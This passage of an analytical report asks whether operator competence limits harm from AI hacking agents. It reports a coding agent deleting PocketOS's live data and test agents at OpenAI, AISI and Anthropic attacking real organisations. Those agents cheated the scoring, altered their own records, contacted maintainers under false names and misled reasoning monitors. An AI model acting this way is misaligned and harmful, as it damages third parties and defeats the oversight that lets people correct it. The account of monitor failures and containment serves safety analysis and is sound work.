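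Monitoring also has to catch misuse in time. AWS discovered the FortiGate campaign through its own research and does not mention any AI company cutting the operator off earlier. The operator divided the work between at least two services, so each may have handled only part of it, and a ban from one would still have left the operator with the other. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since added filters to its most capable models that immediately block some requests, including those for ransomware development and large-scale data theft. Such filters could have interrupted the later stages of the campaign, but the password guessing at the start needed little help from AI.

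Requiring proof of permission from each target's owner would have excluded every attacker described here, whatever their skill. An AI company could demand this proof before its own agent connects to a system, but it could not enforce the rule on scripts that a customer runs on a private server, as the FortiGate operator did. On balance, monitoring had the best chance of limiting this campaign, with identity checks to make it harder for a banned operator to return. The targets' owners could have stopped the break-ins with less effort by closing the login pages to the internet or requiring a second form of authentication.

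All these crimes were deliberate, so they provide little evidence about accidents, but monitoring may help with accidents too. Guru and colleagues designed their score so that an account can rank as concerning even when its user means no harm. They give the example of a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. An identity check would not detect that, and the beginner might not recognise what the agent had made.

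## Operators who cannot check what AI produced

The second premise of the case for competence is that people acquire judgement by doing the work themselves. If so, people who hand the work to AI should be worse at checking it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the most direct test of this. It found that developers who used an AI assistant while working with an unfamiliar tool understood the tool less well afterwards, though some ways of using the assistant seemed to avoid this.

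### What people learn when AI does the work

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

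The developers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and those without it about 65%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

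| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
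| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts did as well as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

The study lasted about an hour and tested knowledge of one tool, so it can't show what years of relying on AI do to someone's judgement. Shen and Tamkin expect, though they didn't test it, that agents will reduce learning further because their users don't have to work out what to ask.

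In the first of Shen and Tamkin's failed pilot studies, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. A provider that tested competence online would have the same problem, and its applicants would have more to gain from cheating.

Other studies support this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites research in which undergraduates did significantly worse at correcting errors in AI-written code than at programming tasks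 designed by their instructors. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident. This misplaced confidence is worrying because people who know they can't check something may at least ask for help.

### Does this apply to hacking?

None of these experiments tested security analysts, so applying their results to people who direct offensive agents requires some inference. That seems reasonable for technical checking, because working out why a program fails is much like working out whether an agent has found a real vulnerability. The inference is weaker for foreseeing side effects, which none of the studies measured.

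The closest study of hacking, Schachner and Wachter's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed one computer science student who had about six years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking. Over almost a year, the student used an agent to attempt capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The agent made it easier to start by giving the student an overview of the field and a structure to follow. The student also tried many strategies and spent little time on each, which Schachner and Wachter think may help people learn strategy.

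This is some evidence that a beginner can learn from an agent. But the student was also one of the authors, most of the evidence comes from the student's own reflections, and nobody tested what the student could do without the agent. A comparison with 29 people who had tried the same challenges measured only performance. Someone who spends a year keeping notes on an agent's work is also probably more like Shen and Tamkin's question-askers than like a user who just wants a result.

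On balance, the evidence supports a narrower version of the premise, that people who let AI do the work tend to learn less about checking it. Using AI doesn't make this inevitable, so a rule requiring operators to have learned without AI would exclude some competent people.

### Invalid reports to curl

The open-source project curl shows what can happen when people pass on AI output that they can't check. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Daniel Stenberg leads the small group that maintains the code and handles vulnerability reports.

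From 2019, curl paid rewards for valid reports through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. It then received a stream of "slop", AI-written reports that looked plausible but described no real flaw. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes how Stenberg tried to stop it. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026) called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

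Slop is a problem because a report takes far less time to write than to check. An agent can produce one in minutes, but a maintainer then has to read it, try to reproduce the fault and decide whether an attacker could use it. If 20 people each send one false report that takes two hours to check, they use up a working week of a maintainer's time, though none of them does much harm individually. A competent operator would have checked the report before sending it. Most of these reporters probably don't mean to harm the maintainers, whom they have never met, so this is a kind of accident.

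Then the reports got better. Fewer arrived in February, though Stenberg still mentioned slop in his weekly message of 12 February. By 11 April he described their quality as high, even though AI had helped with most of them, and they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. In October, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, according to Stenberg's message of 16 October.

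curl didn't test anyone's skill to achieve this. Ending the payments may explain why there were fewer bad reports, but it can't explain why there were so many more good ones. Better models probably can. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, AI models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Improvements in the tool can therefore make up for some of what its operators don't know.

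Many reports now describe a genuine bug that isn't a vulnerability. For example, a crash that curl's own user causes by typing a strange command is just a bug, while a flaw that lets a malicious website crash curl or take it over is a vulnerability. Telling them apart still requires knowing how people use the program and what an attacker could control.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, went through 45 findings from Anthropic's scanning service. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, and someone who couldn't read the code would have had no reason to doubt it. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that too many were labelled vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of the reports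 curl had received from all sources earlier in the year.

Professional skill doesn't remove this problem either. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week in June examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg wrote about it on 12 June, the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others may still have been worth fixing, but a skilled hacker doesn't necessarily know what matters to a particular project.

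In a message of 24 October, Stenberg suspects that some people who propose code changes to curl also don't understand what their agent made, and paste in long AI-written explanations for that reason. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI. Its disclosure policy also asks people to explain issues briefly "in your own human voice". This request is a small check of competence, though an AI model can imitate a human voice.

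### Reputation as a test of competence

Bug-bounty platforms already have something close to a competence condition. On HackerOne, researchers gain points when an organisation confirms a report and lose points when it rejects one as invalid. The platform averages the points over each researcher's reports, and an organisation can require a minimum average to submit. Newcomers get a limited number of trial reports to build a record. For example, if researchers gained 7 points for a valid report and lost 5 for an invalid one, their average would stay above zero only if more than about 42% of their reports were valid.

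This has advantages over an exam because the people who have to deal with bad reports judge researchers by their actual work, and nobody has to define competence in advance. Researchers can use as much AI as they like, provided they check the results.

A reputation rule works only if people can't easily start again with a new account. curl's bans failed because people could, so a reputation threshold needs an identity check, or at least strict limits on new accounts. A good reputation score, like a good score on an unsupervised exam, may also reflect the agent's ability more than the operator's.

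The score also doesn't measure the skills needed to prevent many accidents, because someone can find hundreds of flaws in copies of programs on their own computer without having to consider what else a command might affect. And the threshold only controls who may submit reports, so it doesn't restrict who may run the agent.

### More valid reports than maintainers can handle

Even perfect reports take work to handle. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, selected organisations use its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to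 the ledger in the previous two months.

The comparison is harsher than the evidence justifies, because most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, which had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the higher figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its own products.

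Still, 12% is low, and findings are waiting at each stage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, other maintainers asked the company to slow down.

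If exaggerated severity ratings make nearly every finding look urgent, maintainers have to sort the queue again. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Carefully checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for vulnerabilities, in which someone verifies each finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. The search has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. Checking probably explains only part of the difference, because these are Cornelißen's own figures and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000.

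Operators could also send a patch with each report, but checking a patch takes skill too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged. Some patches passed the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability, so an operator who relied on the tests would have sent them. The vulnerabilities were unusually hard, and newer models may do better.

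Requiring operators to be competent would reduce the number of false and exaggerated reports, but it wouldn't add any maintainers. It could even lengthen the queue if competent operators use the same agents to find more real flaws. Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low or medium severity directly on its public issue list, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes this as a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers. However, it also lets attackers read about those flaws before curl has fixed them.

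### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations for car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential.

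The agent tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a code that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. One command with that token erased the live data and the backups in nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

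Crane didn't know that the token he had created to manage web addresses could also delete data, and he left it where the agent could read it. He relied on Railway's backups, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. He also treated written instructions against destructive commands as a safeguard, though nothing forced the agent to follow them.

Railway's design made those misjudgements much more damaging. According to Crane, every token had full authority over a customer's account, and customers could not create a narrower one. The deletion command required no confirmation, and the backups were stored on the same volume as the data. If the token had been limited to web addresses, the same command would have failed regardless of what Crane knew.

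The Freedom of the Press Foundation blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. Crane never deliberately made that decision, but leaving a token with full permissions in a readable file had the same effect. His account is biased, since he blames Railway and Cursor and has contacted lawyers. He also quotes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. The Verge advises caution about a chatbot's description of its own behaviour, and reports that the data was eventually recovered. Particle.news reports that Railway has since added a delay to deletions.

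A test of hacking skill might not have prevented any of this. Crane runs a software company, and learning to write exploits teaches a person little about where a hosting company keeps its backups. A test of safe operation might have helped more if it had covered which credentials the agent could reach and whether a recent backup existed somewhere else. It would have had to focus on preparation, because the mistake took nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to notice and stop.

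Narrow permissions and delayed deletion are more reliable safeguards for ordinary coding agents, but they are harder to apply to an offensive agent. In a penetration test, searching for a forgotten token and trying it is often part of the job, and the operator doesn't control how much access the client's tokens grant. The client can still keep backups out of the agent's reach, but the operator has to know to ask about them before the agent starts.

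## Skilled operators who misjudged how far an attack would reach

PocketOS lost its data during ordinary software work, but security specialists have had similar accidents while deliberately running attacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents under test had targeted real organisations or people outside the test. The staff running those tests knew far more about hacking than most of an AI company's customers do, but they still misjudged how far the attacks would reach, often because of an assumption that nobody had checked for some time.

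### How a tester estimates a blast radius

A careful tester asks five questions before running anything. Suppose the baker's tester wants to request every order page in turn:

| Question | How the tester finds out | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| What can the action reach? | Read the network plan, ask the owner and the hosting company | The dentist's booking system is on the same server |
| With what privileges? | Check what the account can do, whatever its purpose | A customer login can read orders, an administrator login can delete them |
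| Does it spread? | Check whether one step starts others | Requesting pages ends with the last order. Trying every password found along the way may not end there |
| Can anyone undo it? | Restore a backup before the test, to see whether it works | Deleted orders can come back. A leaked address stays leaked |
| How soon would someone notice? | Ask who is watching, and at what hours | The dentist's receptionist, but not before Monday morning |

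The damage an action does before someone stops it is roughly the damage per minute multiplied by the minutes it takes someone to notice and react. If a script corrupts ten of a bakery's orders a minute, and the baker notices after five minutes and needs one more to stop it, the script spoils 60 orders. If the baker notices after twelve hours, it spoils about 7,200. When an action spreads, the damage per minute also rises while nobody is watching.

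A tester running a script answers the questions for one known action, but an agent chooses its own actions, so the tester has to answer them for everything the agent could do with its access. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar warns that a company's permission to attack its own systems doesn't keep an agent within those systems, and that the agent may attack the company's suppliers too.

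### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and meant the worm to take up little of each computer's time. The release was not an authorized penetration test, but he did not intend the scale of the damage. By a common and very rough estimate, the worm reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. Many of the infected machines became too slow to use.

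Morris had tried to limit how often the worm copied itself. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy, and if so, it normally moved on. But administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one in seven times that a machine reported one. He also designed copies to disappear when someone shut the machine down, which the court says typically happened every week or two.

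To see why this failed, suppose every machine already has one copy, and each copy checks seven machines an hour. All seven checks find an existing copy, but one of the machines gets another anyway. Each copy therefore produces one more an hour, so the total doubles hourly. With a more cautious ratio of one in 70, the total would grow by 10% an hour.

| Hours | Copies per machine at one in seven | Copies per machine at one in 70 |
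|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.1 |

Real machines would have slowed severely well before they held 256 copies, which would have limited further copying. But the more cautious ratio only delays the buildup, giving about 10 copies per machine after a day and 97 after two.

The restarts could have kept the number of copies down if the worm had been slow enough. If each machine restarts about once a week, at random times, a copy lasts a week on average. The total then stays level only if each copy makes about one new copy in its lifetime. Since the worm copied itself onto one in seven of the already infected machines it checked, each copy could check only about seven of them a week, or one a day. The worm was far faster than that. According to the court, Morris underestimated how often a machine would be checked for an existing copy.

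He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late.

Morris could write exploits, and he had considered how the worm would spread and what would remove it. His mistake was misjudging one rate, which he could have measured on a few machines in a laboratory.

### Office habits on an industrial network

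A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network and lists the machines that reply. It is usually a tester's first step, and on an office network it is almost always harmless. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short guide from the American government laboratory Sandia, describes what happened when people ran ping sweeps on networks that control physical equipment.

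In one case, a network sweep activated a nine-foot robot arm whose controller was on standby. The arm swung 180 degrees, and the person in the room happened to be standing out of its reach. In another, someone ran a sweep only to inventory the machines on the network. It froze a system that controlled chip production and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

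In the third case, a gas utility hired a security consultancy to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours.

Duggan doesn't name the companies, date the cases, describe the training of the people involved or count the sweeps that did no harm, and only the gas case mentions hired testers. The stories are still believable because the technical explanation is good. Control systems stay in service much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations old and their networks slow, and a burst of test traffic can overload them. Their software also handles a narrow range of messages in normal use, so nobody discovers sloppy programming until a scanner sends something unusual.

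The guide therefore replaces nearly all the usual methods for testing office networks. Testers should find out which machines exist by reading the configuration of the network equipment, following the cables by hand or listening passively to the traffic. They should look for vulnerabilities by looking up the installed software versions or scanning a duplicate system. The operating staff should know that a test is under way, and someone who can run the process manually should be present.

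An excellent tester of office networks might know none of this. Such a tester may even be more dangerous than a beginner. The beginner would probably hesitate before touching the controls of a gas pipeline, but the expert has run the same scan many times and may not. The same five questions apply to office networks and pipelines, but answering them requires knowledge of the particular equipment. A single certificate of competence would have to cover many kinds of system or state which ones its holder understands.

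### What the AI testers assumed

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic were all measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They ran the models without the filters that block misuse in the public products, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. Safety therefore depended heavily on which systems the agents could reach.

OpenAI believed that its agents could not reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tested them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and expected agents with different tasks to work separately. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 exploit-writing tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages, share their discoveries and get online. OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production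 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the records at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Before the run, a tester could easily have concluded that the agents had no reason to attack another company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got answers to their tasks by cheating. They had read how the public version of ExploitGym is scored, reasoned that the scoring program might reject such answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI adds that its own version of the test didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the agents would have gained nothing.

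AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff deliberately gave the agents internet access, expecting them to use it to download tools. Staff had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. They ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and contacted the maintainers under false names.

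Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs, or 21% of the 43 runs it took part in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other one, or 3% of its 35. These percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent: later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But they suggest that an operator's experience with one model can be a poor guide to the next.

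The software developer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted these agents' network access, and thought the result was to be expected once AISI had also switched off the filters. He was writing after OpenAI and Anthropic had published reports of their own incidents, which made the danger easier to see.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, thought its agents were offline, and told them so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident in tests from the same partner. The four went as follows:

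- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the agent used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.
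- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from AISI's, in which the access was deliberate. The difference matters for judging the operators, because AISI knew the facts but underestimated the risk, while Anthropic had a fact wrong. Anthropic could probably have checked that fact in a minute by trying to load a web page from inside the test machine.

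### Two gaps in the experts' knowledge

A commercial penetration test normally begins with a written scope. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its four prompts contained one. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI published its prompt. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concludes from it that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break them. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published its prompt.

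This looks like Duggan's problem again. People who build tests for AI models work with invented targets, where a list of forbidden systems seems pointless. A professional penetration tester might have written one out of habit, and it would probably have helped in some of these cases. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive and stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised the limits without a list. One described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but then put the goal first, while others refused to take part.

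The other gap concerns tasks that an agent cannot complete. A human tester who finds no way in will usually report that and stop. These agents kept searching, further and further from the target. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. AISI had sometimes given agents the wrong instructions, which made the challenge look impossible unless they went beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in other runs with the correct instructions. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when the agent could not reach its fictional target.

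Competent operators therefore now need to know that an impossible task makes an agent more dangerous. Years of manual hacking probably couldn't have taught them this, and even professional model testers underestimated the danger until July.

### How long it took to notice

| Incident | Activity began | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July, after earlier episodes from May | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July |
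| AISI | 25 July | Its security team on 28 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April, for the earliest | Its own review of records on 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Its own review of records in August |

AISI responded the quickest. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

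OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of the response still didn't understand why the message board mattered.

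On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July.

The decision of 27 June is the most troubling part of the record, because trained people had much of the relevant information and misjudged it. Their mistake is partly excusable, because an agent that scans a network and looks for ways in is doing roughly what it should in a test of hacking ability. Activity that would alarm anyone on an ordinary company network is normal in such a test, so an operator has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

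Agents can also make it harder for operators to see how far an attack has reached. OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions so that the scoring program wouldn't detect the cheating, and AISI's agent edited its earlier posts when a member of the public challenged it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but nobody noticed those cases at the time either. The company began looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. It searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents by the next day, but missed the fourth because it had left out a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

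Victims do not reliably notice attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, which had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. McKerchar calls the attack loud and thinks agents will find it difficult to avoid detection. But of the three companies in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

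In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had said they believed everything was simulated, but by September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have taken those statements at face value. Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and when researchers edited the record to make this clearer, it mostly carried on. An operator or a monitoring program that uses an agent's reasoning to judge whether the agent is safe could make the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the old record, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the agent's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

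### What the three organisations changed

Whenever OpenAI trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. It has also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the presumption behind the June decision. New rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

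OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is a weak test of how the monitoring would handle a different one.

AISI introduced live monitoring and controls on internet access before resuming its riskiest tests. It now also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and is auditing old tests for behaviour it may have missed. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners who run its unreleased models without safeguards, and has added live monitors that can block an action. Its pre-release tests now include a challenge with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer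 models.

Most of these measures restrict the agent or monitor it. OpenAI's rules for stopping a run are the main exception, and they work by leaving less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

### Whether expertise helped

Expertise clearly did not prevent these accidents, but it is harder to say how often skilled operators have them. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI had 10 in 122, or about one in 12. These rates are a poor comparison of how careful the two staffs were, because most of Anthropic's runs probably had no open route to the internet, whereas AISI had provided one.

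Experts may have limited the harm at AISI by responding quickly once the alert came. They did not catch the problem quickly at OpenAI, which had warnings from late May but did not understand them until 20 July, or at Anthropic, whose incidents had been over for some time before anyone knew of them.

Outsiders also did much to limit how far the attacks reached. A maintainer refused the malicious code that AISI's agent submitted, and PyPI's security systems removed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. AISI admits that in several cases the attack was only narrowly contained, and that containing it depended on people being vigilant.

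Expertise probably made the most difference after an attack. Once OpenAI had published, Anthropic knew what to look for and had kept the records to search. AISI could review all 122 runs using software and specialists. Someone like the baker, whose agent had quietly broken into a stranger's database, would probably never find out or warn the stranger. But much of this capacity belonged to the organisations, which had security teams, complete logs and the computing power to read millions of transcripts. A test of an individual operator's skill would not measure those resources.

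Nobody has given unskilled operators the same agents under the same conditions, so the incidents can't show whether expertise lowered the risk. Beginners might have ignored an alert that AISI's staff acted on within minutes. But they might also have had fewer accidents, because they would have used the public versions of the models. OpenAI found that an agent's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

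Misjudgments by skilled operators complicate any rule that gives proven experts a model with fewer safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's agent is half as likely as a beginner's to leave the permitted scope, and that removing the safeguards makes an agent ten times as likely to leave it. Experts' agents without safeguards would then leave the scope five times as often per job as beginners' agents with them. Experts might still be the right people to have the unrestricted model, since they can do more good with it, but they would need tighter containment than beginners.

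## OpenAI's access tiers based on verified identity

OpenAI decides who may use its less restricted models mainly by checking applicants' identities and, for the strongest models, which organisation they belong to. It publishes no requirement to pass an exam, hold a certificate or demonstrate any skill. The programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

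### From a pilot to two tiers

A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from the code's owner or from someone who plans to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for its trusted access programme. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran separate automated classifiers to flag or block suspicious ones. Both could hinder legitimate security work. By checking who users were, OpenAI could relax these safeguards for some and keep them for everyone else. Individuals verified their identity, and researchers or teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

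In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.4 that refused less and could look for flaws in programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave it to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted, so proof of identity was not enough to get access. Willison (2026) pointed out that the best tools still required an extra application form.

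GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for it. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote one but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site and tested it on a practice server. The request gave a web address but no evidence that the site's owner had agreed.

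An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber went to only about 30 partners in June, according to CyberMaterial. OpenAI introduced the current tiers in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The Blue tier switched off the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier gave access to a new specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next general model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests.

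OpenAI released its newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

### The rules in force

OpenAI's help pages gave these rules in late November 2026:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses, governments | Businesses. A few individuals have access as exceptions |
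| What OpenAI checks | For individuals, identity and a hardware login key. For businesses, a company check and an internal review | The company check, a separate review for Red, and a central company login. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| What the models do | Refuse less on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Refuse less on those and on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6-Cyber is also available |
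| Intended work | Reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents, checking patches | Penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits for controlled research |
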